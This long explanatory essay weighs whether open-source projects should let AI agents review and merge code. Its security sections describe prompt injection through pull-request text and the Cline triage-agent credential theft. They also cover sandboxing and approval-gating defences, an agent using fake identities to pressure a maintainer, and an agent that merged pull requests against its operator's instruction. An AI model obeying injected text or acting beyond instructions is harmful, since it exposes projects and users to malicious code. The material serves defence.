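None of the five policies lets an agent decide alone to accept the renamed argument. They differ much more on the formatting fix. Apache Magpie would eventually let an agent merge it, and Fedora might. LLVM would require a person to approve the merge, and the kernel would require a person's signature. A Rust team could exempt such fixes from review and let its bot merge them after the tests pass, without needing an agent's opinion.

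Policies cover closing issues the least, although agents already do it on a large scale. Fedora and Rust restrict what AI may decide about a proposed change, but neither has a specific rule about agents closing bug reports. Rust has a general ban on replacing human judgement with a model's, which a maintainer could reasonably apply to issues. A reporter whose issue was closed by an agent would have stronger grounds to object if the rule mentioned closing issues.

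All five projects wrote the first version of their rules before GitHub let Copilot's approvals count in September 2026. Rust's rule already covers the new setting, because it bars teams from using Copilot's approval in place of a person's. GitHub leaves the feature off by default, but in a project without such a rule, a single administrator can turn it on without breaking a policy or asking the other maintainers.

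## What are the security risks of giving a repository agent powers?

An agent that triages or reviews for a public repository has to read what outsiders write, whatever the project's policy lets it do. Anyone can file an issue, comment on it or open a pull request, and some of that text may be written to change what the agent does.

### How an outsider can steer an agent

A language model receives its task and the material to work on as one stretch of text. When a maintainer asks an agent to review a pull request that renames an argument, the model reads the maintainer's instructions along with the contributor's description, code and comments. It usually works out which parts are instructions, but this isn't guaranteed. In a prompt injection, an outsider writes text that the model treats as an instruction. For example, the contributor might add a note to the description telling any reviewing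 agent that the maintainers have already agreed on the new name and that only an approval is missing. A person would probably look for that discussion, but an agent might approve without checking.

Apache Magpie holds that no technique for writing prompts removes this weakness. A chart from the International AI Safety Report 2026, reproduced by the security company Aikido, shows that models released between May 2024 and August 2025 gradually became better at resisting it, but most were still vulnerable. Newer models may well do better.

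A public repository also lets an attacker try many times, just as an author can keep asking Copilot for an approval. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and a maintainer might notice them. Still, a low success rate per attempt isn't enough protection when the agent can do serious damage.

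The damage an agent can do when an outsider redirects it depends on what it can access. If it can only comment, it will post a bad comment. If its approval counts, the outsider gains an approval, and if it can merge, the outsider may get code into the project. The agent may also have access to things nobody meant to give it, such as passwords stored on the machine where it runs. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in a workflow on GitHub Actions, the company's automation service, runs with the same level of trust by default, so an agent there could read credentials and contact any server. That suited conventional automation, which follows fixed steps, but it is dangerous for a program that outsiders can redirect.

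### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025 its developers added a workflow in which Anthropic's model Claude triaged new issues. Its permissions only let it read the repository and write on issues, not change code. But it responded to issues from any GitHub user, and it could run shell commands, which are instructions to the computer's operating system. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company's account of what followed, compares this to giving every GitHub user shell access.

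This happened because an outsider could use an issue to steer the agent, and the agent's environment was not fully separate from the one that published releases.

On 17 February 2026 someone used one of Cline's publishing tokens, a credential that works like a password, to release version 2.3.0 of its command-line tool on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The release differed from the previous version only in its version number and an added script that installed OpenClaw, the AI assistant whose maintainers built ClawSweeper, on the user's computer. The company published a corrected version and revoked the token about eight hours later.

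AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* attributes the release to an unknown actor who reportedly exploited the triage agent to obtain the credentials. It quotes the security company Socket, which put the tool's downloads at around 90,000 a week. That averages about 4,300 in eight hours, but neither the entry nor the post-mortem gives the number of people who installed version 2.3.0.

Rizwan describes the impact as low because the added script was harmless, the exposure was short and the release affected only the command-line tool. The company also reports that nobody accessed user data, and that it checked every version published since December and found no other unauthorised release. These are the company's own findings, although anyone can compare the two npm packages. The outcome could have been worse, because a person who can publish a package can put almost anything in it.

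The company had several chances to prevent the release. Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January, but the company did nothing until he made it public on 9 February. It then removed the triage workflows within 30 minutes and started replacing its credentials. But somebody deleted the wrong npm token, and the web page staff used to check their work showed no active tokens, so the exposed token kept working for another eight days. A prompt response to Khan's first report would probably have prevented the release, even though the agent had far too much access.

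Afterwards Cline made several changes:

- It removed the AI triage workflows. Any future automation will be read-only and have no shell access.
- It isolated the workflows that handle publishing credentials from the others.
- It stopped using long-lived npm tokens. The release workflow now proves its identity to npm when it publishes.
- Each release carries a signed record of the source commit and the workflow run that produced it.
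- When staff revoke a credential, they test that it has stopped working.

If a project has no long-lived token, attackers have no lasting password to steal. The signed record also lets users recognise a package that didn't come from the usual workflow, but it doesn't show whether the source code was safe. If an agent merged a malicious change and the project released it in the normal way, the record would still be valid.

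### Errors without an attacker

An agent can also misuse its powers with no outsider involved. Manji's agent merged two pull requests after he had told it to take no action, and nobody had tampered with its instructions. A project can estimate how often such mistakes happen by checking a sample of the agent's work. That estimate is a poor guide to how often attacks will succeed, because attackers look for cases the agent gets wrong. A review agent that catches 60% of accidental bugs may catch far fewer planted ones, since an attacker can choose the kinds of bugs that agents tend to miss.

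Release automation can go wrong without a language model too. StepSecurity, a company that monitors npm, described a project that published more than 70 identical versions because a bug stopped its program from applying a label. The program published a new version every 30 minutes, so the loop must have lasted about a day and a half. A maintainer fixed the bug the day StepSecurity reported it. A daily limit on releases would have stopped the loop early, but a limit of one release per run wouldn't have helped, because each run published only one. A project that lets an agent start releases needs a daily limit too.

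Valkey, an open-source database, uses an agent to prepare releases. TFiR's *How to Use AI Agents in Open Source Without Losing Architectural Control*, an interview with the maintainer Madelyn Olson, explains that the agent copies chosen commits from the development branch to the release branch, runs the tests and tries to resolve any failures. If it can't, a maintainer takes over. Maintainers also confirm that the agent is copying the right commits. Techstrong.it reports that tests and human review remain part of the process.

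In Techstrong TV's *AI Agents Ease Open Source Maintainer Burdens*, Olson said that the project had released version 9.1 that day, "Unintentionally." She meant that the release happened to coincide with the conference where she was speaking, not that the agent had released it by accident. She had used the agent the night before so that the release could go ahead in the morning.

Valkey has prepared for a legal accident. It began as a copy of the database Redis, but the two now have incompatible licences, so Valkey can't legally accept commits from Redis. Olson told TFiR that an agent might unknowingly copy one. The copied code could work perfectly and pass every test, so Valkey compares contributions with a long list of Redis commits, and a language model rechecks any match. This kind of check is best at finding direct copies. If an agent rewrote the Redis code in a different form, the comparison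 might miss it, and the code would never reach the model.

### Separating the proposal from the action

An agent with no power to change anything is safe but not very useful, since somebody else has to apply its labels and post its comments. GitHub Agentic Workflows, the system behind Syme's Repo Assist, gives that job to a separate component. Its designers assume that the agent will try to do things it shouldn't. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, a run goes roughly like this:

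1. The system checks whether the person who triggered the workflow has a suitable role, and cleans up the text. For example, it removes links to sites that aren't on an approved list and cuts off very long passages.
2. The agent starts in a container, an isolated environment, with read-only access to the repository. It can contact only approved internet addresses.
3. When the agent wants to post a comment or open a pull request, it writes the proposal to a file.
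4. After the agent has finished, a second agent examines the proposals for leaked secrets, malicious code and actions outside the task. It has no write access, and if it finds a threat, the workflow stops.
5. Separate jobs carry out the remaining proposals. Each has only the permissions that its own type of action requires.

Fixed rules also limit the agent's output. A maintainer might allow only comments and pull requests, with at most three pull requests per run. Even an outsider who took complete control of the agent couldn't use it to write to the repository directly.

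GitHub also keeps passwords and keys away from the agent. A coding agent needs a key to contact a language model, so a separate program holds the key and forwards the agent's requests. Code running inside the agent's container can't read the key but may still be able to use the model through that program, so a hijacked agent could run up a bill.

Hiding everything else is harder because the agent needs compilers and other tools. GitHub gives it read-only access to the machine's files and hides selected folders, so the agent can still read any folder that nobody thought to hide.

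The agent that checks for threats may be misled by whatever misled the agent it is checking. By default it uses the same kind of model, with different instructions, and it also reads text that an attacker may have shaped. A project can add conventional scanners, which search for things like known types of password and don't follow instructions in the text.

Even permitted actions may have unexpected effects. In the Node.js project, adding a certain label starts a CI run, so an agent allowed to add labels could start one. Maintainers need to know what their other automation does with an agent's output before they decide which actions to allow.

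The workflows are protected partly because they ignore issues from untrusted contributors and pull requests from forks, the copies of a repository in which people without write access normally prepare their changes. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* explains that a maintainer can change the setting for forks. Maintainers may be tempted to do so because pull requests from forks take up the most time.

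A maintainer can weaken the design in other ways. The system's strict mode rejects a workflow that gives the agent write access or uses wildcards in its list of approved sites, but GitHub says custom steps and integrations need a separate review. A custom step that puts a publishing token within the agent's reach would recreate the kind of exposure Cline had.

Logs help people work out afterwards what happened. The system also flags unusual behaviour. For example, it marked one run of GitHub's AI Moderator for review because the agent took 16 turns to handle a pull request, while an earlier run had taken none. This check is crude because a thorough investigation would trigger it as easily as an attack. The agent may also have already posted its comments or applied its labels by the time somebody reads the alert.

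### Layers on a maintainer's computer

GitHub runs its agents on temporary machines. A maintainer who runs one on their own laptop has more to lose, because the laptop may hold private email, personal files and the keys to several projects. Apache Magpie therefore requires a sandbox around every program that the agent starts. By default, the sandbox blocks the agent from most files outside the project and from every server that the project hasn't listed. Its own version has these layers:

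| Layer | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Clean environment | Keys that the maintainer's terminal would otherwise pass on to the agent | Keys that the project passes on deliberately |
| File and network sandbox | Files outside the project and servers that aren't on its list | Misuse of the permitted files and servers |
| Gateways for containers | Direct control of the program that runs containers, which could expose the rest of the computer | Anything the gateways' rules permit |
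| Tool permissions | Particular files and commands | The same action through a different command |
| Forced confirmation | Changes visible to others that no person has seen | Changes that a person confirms without reading |

Apache Magpie uses its list of forbidden commands to catch clumsy attacks and relies on the operating system for the real protection, because the operating system can block access to a file itself, while a list would have to cover every route to it.

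Network limits have a similar gap. An agent that can contact GitHub also has a place to publish text, so a hijacked agent could leak private text without contacting a suspicious server. Apache Magpie closes this gap by asking a person to confirm any command that changes something on GitHub. Vercel's separate sandboxes reduce what a hijacked agent could leak.

### A sandboxed agent can still approve the wrong change

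These measures limit what an agent can reach but don't improve its judgement. Suppose a project runs its review agent in a sandbox with no secrets or internet access, where it can only approve changes. The contributor who wants to rename the argument falsely claims in the description that the maintainers have agreed to it. The agent accepts the claim and approves the change. The sandbox doesn't prevent this, because the agent has read no forbidden file and taken no forbidden action. If the project counts the agent's approval, the contributor has met the approval requirement with a false statement.

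Isolating an agent in a sandbox does little to limit the harm from a bad approval, because the approved code can run elsewhere. After the merge, it may run in the project's release workflow, where publishing credentials are available, and later on users' computers. Approval is therefore the most dangerous output of an agent whose approval counts toward merging. A project could limit the risk by counting the agent's approval only where a conventional program can confirm the result. For a formatting fix, for example, a formatter would give the same answer whatever the contributor had written in the description.

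For everything else, projects mostly rely on a person to read the change before approving it, but outsiders can pressure people too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a test in which an agent created fake identities to press a real maintainer to accept malicious code, and the maintainer refused.

In a less hostile exchange, a maintainer of Anaconda, Fedora's installer, merged an incorrect fix from an AI system, according to a message on a Fedora mailing list in May 2026. The system had submitted the fix through a contributor's account and answered each objection with generated arguments, which eventually overwhelmed the maintainer. Adam Williamson of Fedora's quality assurance team reported that the account's owner later said somebody had compromised his credentials and he wasn't behind the system. It's therefore unclear whether this was an attack or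 a badly run experiment.

An agent can keep replying for as long as someone pays for it, so it can outlast a volunteer, who gets tired. Projects can reduce this advantage by letting a reviewer end the discussion and close the pull request without answering every argument.

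## What are the arguments for and against delegating merge authority?

Supporters of delegation build much of their case on human mistakes, such as the Anaconda maintainer's decision to merge an incorrect fix. Most policies reserve that decision for people, but supporters argue that human reviewers are often hurried, worn down or absent, so an agent doesn't have to be very good to improve on them. Opponents mostly accept that description of human review, but argue that merging involves more than finding bugs.

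Hardly anyone on either side wants an agent to have unrestricted authority to merge changes into a widely used library, and several people who make the best arguments for delegation still merge everything themselves.

### Silence also does harm

Steve Francia, who created Cobra and Afero, describes an unspoken contract in *The Maintainer's Dilemma*. A contributor spends hours on a patch, a reviewer spends hours on it in return, and both learn something. When he wrote the essay, Cobra had 118 open pull requests, and he hadn't meaningfully reviewed a pull request on either project for months. He thinks silence has already broken the contract, and that an AI's reply within a day might be more respectful than no reply.

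The Go project's developers recently debated whether to accept AI-written code, and Rob Pike, one of the language's designers, recommended refusing it. Francia, who used to work with them, answers that he doesn't have paid reviewers as Go does, so a pull request he refuses sits there. Funding is unlikely to solve this soon, since the Secure Open Source Fund, which supported him, covers only about 200 projects.

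An agent that only comments can ensure that contributions get a response, but users don't get a fix until someone merges it. Whether an agent should merge depends on how much damage a bad merge does. The agent in the earlier example approved 720 good changes and 40 defective ones, a ratio of 18 to 1. Merging everything it approves is better than merging nothing only if the average bad merge does less than 18 times as much harm as the average good merge does good. A small command-line tool might well meet that condition. Afero handles files for hundreds of thousands of projects, so one missed security hole could outweigh years of small fixes. Francia plans to let AI handle the volume of work on Afero while he stays responsible for the judgement.

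### Changes that hardly need a reader

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that the company's engineers often waited hours for a first review and then received a few remarks about variable names. Cloudflare now has a system of agents that approves clean code and blocks serious problems. In *Joy & Curiosity #105*, Thorsten Ball describes people at other companies who can't fix a small annoyance without approval, and so keep ten pull requests open and constantly up to date. Ball works at Amp, which makes a coding agent and lets agents ship changes to production. Both accounts come from companies with products to promote, but Willison also argues that reading every line was never the most effective way to validate a change.

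Reviewers themselves treat some changes as routine. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people with experience of code review in 31 countries. They found most of them through GitHub projects and LinkedIn, so the sample favours visible open-source developers who cared enough to answer. Almost half had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. The survey asked how likely they were to accept a change that passed CI without requesting further explanation. These are the shares who answered "likely" or "very likely":

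| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactoring meant to leave behaviour unchanged | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Someone who accepts a change without asking for an explanation may still have read it. The survey's questions about AI-written changes always came second, and their wording stressed human explanation more, so the true gaps are probably smaller.

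The refactoring row shows the weakness of the argument. Refactoring looks trivial because it is supposed to leave the code's behavior unchanged, but reviewers were much less willing to trust that when AI had written the code. Something therefore has to confirm that a change is trivial before anyone can skip reading it. Where a formatter can do that, a rule-based bot can merge the change without a language model, so the argument is strongest where an agent adds least. A spelling correction in the documentation is a better case for an agent, because no formatter can check whether the new sentence is right, and a mistake there does little damage.

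Sorting changes by risk could also reduce delays. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) used language models to label a sample of 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, then built a theory of how AI affects review. Under this theory, requiring human sign-off for every change lengthens the wait, and requiring it only for material changes shortens it. The researchers present this as a hypothesis based on developers' claims and haven't tested it.

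### Projects that nobody is watching

Ben Balter wrote a WordPress plugin for managing documents in 2011, when he was a student. More than 2,000 sites use it, including the UK Ministry of Justice's intranet. He made seven commits in 2023 and four in 2024, and at one point the plugin went 14 months without a release. Each of the two releases in 2024 came out on the day a developer at the ministry asked for it.

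Balter then put agents to work on the plugin. In *AI made open source fun again*, Balter (2026) reports that by 7 November 2026 it had received 756 commits that year, 478 of them from his agents. He argues that projects die when catching up is harder than ignoring them, and that agents have made catching up easier.

Supporters of delegation could also argue that if a ministry depends on a plugin whose author has stopped maintaining it, an agent with merge rights could keep it patched until the author returns. But Balter revived the project while reading every diff and making the decisions himself. His agents made about three commits every two days, few enough for one person to read. Syme's work with Repo Assist also suggests that dormant projects recover at the pace of a person's decisions.

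The decision is harder when a project's maintainer never returns. Known security holes stay open without an agent, but if an agent can merge, the code changes while nobody is there to notice a mistake or withdraw a bad release. If the package stays the same, its users can at least decide what to do about it. It would be safer to let the agent prepare fixes in public and leave the merge to a new maintainer or to the users who need the fix, but this assumes someone will step forward.

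### How thin is human review?

The developer Julien Danjou no longer reads his pull requests line by line. He sends each one to a group of review agents, settles their disagreements and makes a final check himself. In *Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee*, he admits that he can't prove the agents catch more than he would, but points out that nobody could measure human review either, and that two good reviewers often disagree about the same change. He therefore expects the agents to match an average good reviewer rather than an ideal one.

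*Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026) provides some evidence of how far practice falls short of the ideal. It analysed 25,264 pull requests that agents had written between May and July 2025, in 2,361 repositories with at least 100 stars. In 78.9% of them, a single developer both reviewed the agent's work and committed code. In another 9.8%, one person reviewed the work and committed nothing. Nearly nine in ten therefore involved only one person.

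The study has no category for pull requests without a reviewer, although other researchers find many of them, so some of the people it counts as reviewers may only have merged or closed a pull request. The median repository also had only one or two agent-written pull requests in the three months. But Raida told Help Net Security, in *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, that the pattern also held in small teams with more than 30.

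Projects merged 81.2% of the pull requests that one person handled and 80.3% of those that several people handled, Raida told Help Net Security. Merge rate is no better a measure of quality here than in the earlier studies, so the similar rates don't show whether the extra people made a difference. A pull request counts as merged whether or not a second reviewer got a bug fixed first. The work also differed, since features were the most common type for single reviewers and fixes were the most common for groups. The study didn't count reverts or bug fixes after the merge.

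Other records suggest that review is thin. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers repositories with both agent-written and human-written pull requests. Among agent-written pull requests with a recorded review, agents alone had reviewed 57.63% and people alone 8.08%. Agents alone had also reviewed 52.93% of the human-written ones. A study by Khelifi and colleagues, summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), found that the median pull request received no comments on specific lines, whoever wrote it. However, maintainers can read code without leaving a comment.

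It is unclear whether merging agent-written pull requests without human review is becoming less common. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones. Amplifying found a share of 44.3% in its sample from May and June 2026. The two studies used different samples and may have defined review differently. In Agarwal's data, one comparison between agents and people reversed depending on whether the developer who had started the agent counted as an independent reviewer.

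The evidence supports Danjou's standard for finding bugs. Most projects don't have a careful reviewer, so it's unfair to reject an agent for reading less carefully than one would. However, the lone developer in Raida's data often asked for the change, corrected it and decided to keep it. Even after a hasty review, that person knows what the code is for. If an agent also takes over merging, the project may no longer have anyone who knows this.

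### Answering for a merge

Contributors can ask human maintainers why they merged a change and expect them to explain their reasons. Rust and the Linux kernel both rely on this when they restrict formal review to people. Reviewers in the survey didn't reject AI-written code as such, but 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain it before they began a detailed review. More of them wanted the tests to pass first (66.5%) or a clear description (56.9%). Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls on the reviewer when a pull request looks complete but nobody has explained, checked or taken ownership of it.

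The survey covered contributors who use AI, not agents that merge. But when an agent merges such a change, the debt passes to whoever next has to debug the code.

Supporters of delegation usually argue that whoever enabled the agent is accountable for its merges, much as maintainers already are for dependency updates that a bot merges. If an agent merges a change that renames a function argument and breaks other people's programs, the maintainers can apologise, revert it and change the agent's merge rules. But they can't explain why the new name was worth the disruption, because no person weighed the two before the merge. The agent's log may contain a reason, but a maintainer who first reads it after a complaint knows little more about the decision than the user who complained.

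Apache Magpie adds that users trust a change because of the committer's name on it. But a name guarantees little, since the malicious releases in the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm came from accounts that people already trusted, as Chiang (2026) points out in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*. Supporters could rightly argue that giving an agent its own account would be more honest than putting a person's name on code that the person never read. The account could also build up a record, but to judge it, users would need to know how often the project reverted the agent's merges, and no project publishes that.

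### What contributors learn

In 2017 a stranger, Neil James, filed a bug about a sidebar widget in Balter's plugin. He went on to write features that became major releases and has made more than a thousand contributions. From 2019 to 2024 he did most of the work in every year but one. The plugin survived Balter's absence because of James, long before any agent worked on it.

Cases like James's are why opponents worry that delegation will weaken review as a way of training people, though nobody knows whether he would have stayed if an agent had fixed the widget within minutes. Agarwal and colleagues found many developers who argue that attentive review passes knowledge from senior to junior colleagues and makes a team feel that it owns the code. On this view, automated review weakens both effects. Shallow review also leaves people with a weaker understanding of the code, which makes them worse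 at reviewing the next change.

Some of this is already happening without any delegation. In 45.3% of the survey's 128 usable answers about unequal effort, reviewers said that when a pull request showed little sign of human work, they checked whether it was safe and no longer tried to teach. One said that reviews of AI-written code were "purely transactional". Most were still willing to help people who made an effort. If a newcomer seemed to have submitted unsolicited AI work, 55.6% said they would ask the newcomer to show that they understood it before reviewing it, and only 12.6% said they would close a pull request that looked like raw AI output. The researchers acknowledge that people may describe themselves as more patient than they are.

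Supporters can reply that nobody learns anything from an unanswered pull request. In earlier research cited by Rahman and colleagues, about 30% of surveyed people whose pull requests weren't accepted felt demotivated or discouraged from contributing again. If agents merged routine fixes, maintainers would have more time for human contributors.

That depends on which fixes count as routine. Small corrections are often a person's first contribution. Another study they cite found that casual contributors made up 48.98% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but only 1.73% of the commits, and that their work included typo fixes and documentation. So the changes that are safest to hand to an agent are also how many people get to know a project. A project can set some of them aside for people, as Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, does with certain issues, according to Danjou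 in *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests*. This slows the project somewhat, but it may make up the lost time if one newcomer in a hundred becomes another Neil James.

### Checking what is usually right

People tend to stop checking a tool that is nearly always right. Agarwal and colleagues quote developers who say that polished code makes reviewers less careful, and cite a study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Their own data on merged pull requests suggest the opposite, as do the survey answers. Of the 200 respondents who described a change in their habits, 62.5% said that they now validate AI-written code more actively. Both sets of findings could be true if projects have become stricter while individual reviewers have gradually become less careful.

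Opponents of delegation warn that nobody will supervise an agent once it has a good record. The same problem applies equally to their preferred safeguard, in which a person confirms every merge. Suppose an agent proposes 500 small changes a month and ten of them are faulty. A maintainer with 500 minutes for review could look at each change for one minute, or let the agent merge them all and read a random 50 for ten minutes each. The random sample would contain one faulty change on average, so about nine would stay in the code. Checking every change works better if the one-minute checks catch more than one of the ten.

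A fresh reviewer would probably stop an obviously broken change, but one who has just confirmed 200 harmless changes in a row might not. A project can test this by adding a few deliberately broken changes to the queue and seeing whether anyone stops them. Until somebody runs that test, the tendency to stop checking is a reason to limit how many changes one person confirms, but it doesn't settle whether an agent should merge.

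### Where the project is going

Copilot and Jules couldn't tell Francia whether any of Afero's waiting pull requests belonged in the project, because so much of what he knows about it was never written down. Danjou, who has delegated far more, agrees that unwritten knowledge is the one thing he can't hand over.

A project could write down more of its reasons, as Astro did when it added a comment that stopped its agent from repeating a mistake. But written reasons only cover questions that have come up before, and the choice of direction partly depends on what the maintainers want to spend the next few years on. An agent can predict what they would say about the renamed argument, but if they disagree, the agent is wrong, because the maintainers set the project's direction and can change it when they change their minds.

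Supporters mostly concede this and propose that agents merge only changes that don't affect the project's direction. But small changes add up. Each of 50 convenience options might be harmless and well tested, but together they can turn a simple library into a complicated one that nobody chose. A maintainer who reads them one by one may notice the pattern around the tenth, but a rule applied to each change separately won't catch it unless it also limits how many similar changes agents can merge before a person reviews them.

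### Closing the door to outside pull requests

Some maintainers instead deal with too much code by limiting who can contribute it. Since February 2026, GitHub has let projects turn off pull requests or restrict them to collaborators. Steve Ruiz closed his drawing library tldraw to outside pull requests and asked why, if writing the code is the easy part, he would want someone else to write it. MacManus reports that at Flue, an agent framework from Astro's creator, a program closes every outside pull request and turns it into an issue or a discussion. Mitchell Hashimoto still accepts outside code for his terminal program Ghostty, but he permanently bans people who submit bad AI-generated code and puts their names on a public list.

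Yusuke Wada, the creator of the web framework Hono, reports in *HonoがPRを閉じた理由* ("Why Hono closed its pull requests", 2026) that the project received 82 pull requests between July and September 2025 and 345 in the same months of 2026. Hono has in effect two maintainers, and on 5 October it stopped accepting pull requests from outside. Wada says the quality of submitted code has improved, but he objects to people who scan the repository for something to fix so that they can list a famous project on their profile. He also admits that Hono owes its success to outside pull requests, and calls the decision a sad story. He now asks people to report problems they have actually encountered and to review other people's changes.

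Miguel de Icaza has seen the same improvement in code and drawn the opposite conclusion. About 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, his library for building terminal programs, now involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he says that over the past year the fixes have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right. Maintainers used to half-jokingly tell users who wanted something to send a patch, and now users can. The difference may be that SwiftTerm gets fewer pull requests than Hono, since de Icaza doesn't describe receiving large numbers of them every day.

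Geoffrey Huntley, an engineer, wants to do without pull requests. He proposes that authors publish their code with instructions for changing it, and that users keep their own modified versions. In *OSSは「プルリクエストを送る」から「自分用に直す」へ？*, 一色 (2026) objects that every user then has to maintain a private copy. If a browser changes its rules for extensions, for example, everyone with a modified extension has to make a fix that the author could have made once.

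Delegation is safer in one respect if only collaborators and the project's own agents can open pull requests, because a stranger can't then submit malicious code for an agent to merge. Lars Grammel of Vercel recommends that projects consider using their own agents, whose record they know, instead of necessarily trusting the community's. Outsiders can still plant instructions in an issue, though, and an agent that turns issues into code will read them. Chiang argues that the new limits deal with the volume of contributions but not with attacks through trusted accounts.

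But a project that stops taking outside contributions also loses much of its reason to delegate merging. It no longer has outside contributors waiting for an answer, and Hono's two maintainers can probably read what they and their agents write without letting an agent merge it. They would face pressure to delegate again only if they let their agents produce as much code as outside contributors did, and they can reduce that output whenever they like.

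Limiting pull requests to collaborators also weakens the community, which delegation was meant to protect. Bleasel (2026), in *The value of open source*, counts the community among the things that give an open project its value now that an agent can copy the code in a week. Neil James could still file his bug at Flue or Hono, but he couldn't follow it with a pull request until the maintainers had made him a collaborator, and they would have less of his work to judge him by. Asking outsiders to review code, as Wada does, may be the best substitute, because it teaches people about the project and adds reviewing capacity, which is scarce. It will only work if reviewing wins people the recognition that merged code used to bring.

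### Judging the rule or judging the case

Most of these arguments depend on whether a maintainer who writes a rule and lets an agent apply it has exercised judgement. Supporters think so. Julia's maintainers decided which packages deserved automatic admission, and nobody says they abandoned the registry because they don't look at each one. Projects also give people commit access without knowing what they will merge later. In both cases, someone made a considered decision in advance and can withdraw it.

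Apache Magpie's maintainers would say the same act hands their authority to a program, at least outside the narrow classes they exempt. On this view, judgement means considering a particular change, its author and its effects, and being willing to approve it. Someone writing a rule in advance can't do that, because they don't know the case will arise.

An agent that merges whatever it considers safe lacks the assurances offered by the two examples that supporters rely on. Julia's maintainers could foresee what their rule would admit, because it tests things like the length of a name. A maintainer who gives a colleague commit access can't foresee the colleague's merges, but the colleague judges each one and can answer for it. No person judges the changes an agent merges this way, even if the maintainer assessed the agent carefully and on a long record.

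This hardly matters for the formatting fix, because a formatter determines which changes the rule will allow. For the renamed argument, a supporter of delegation would ask how well the agent had handled earlier renames, while an opponent would ask who had decided on this rename.
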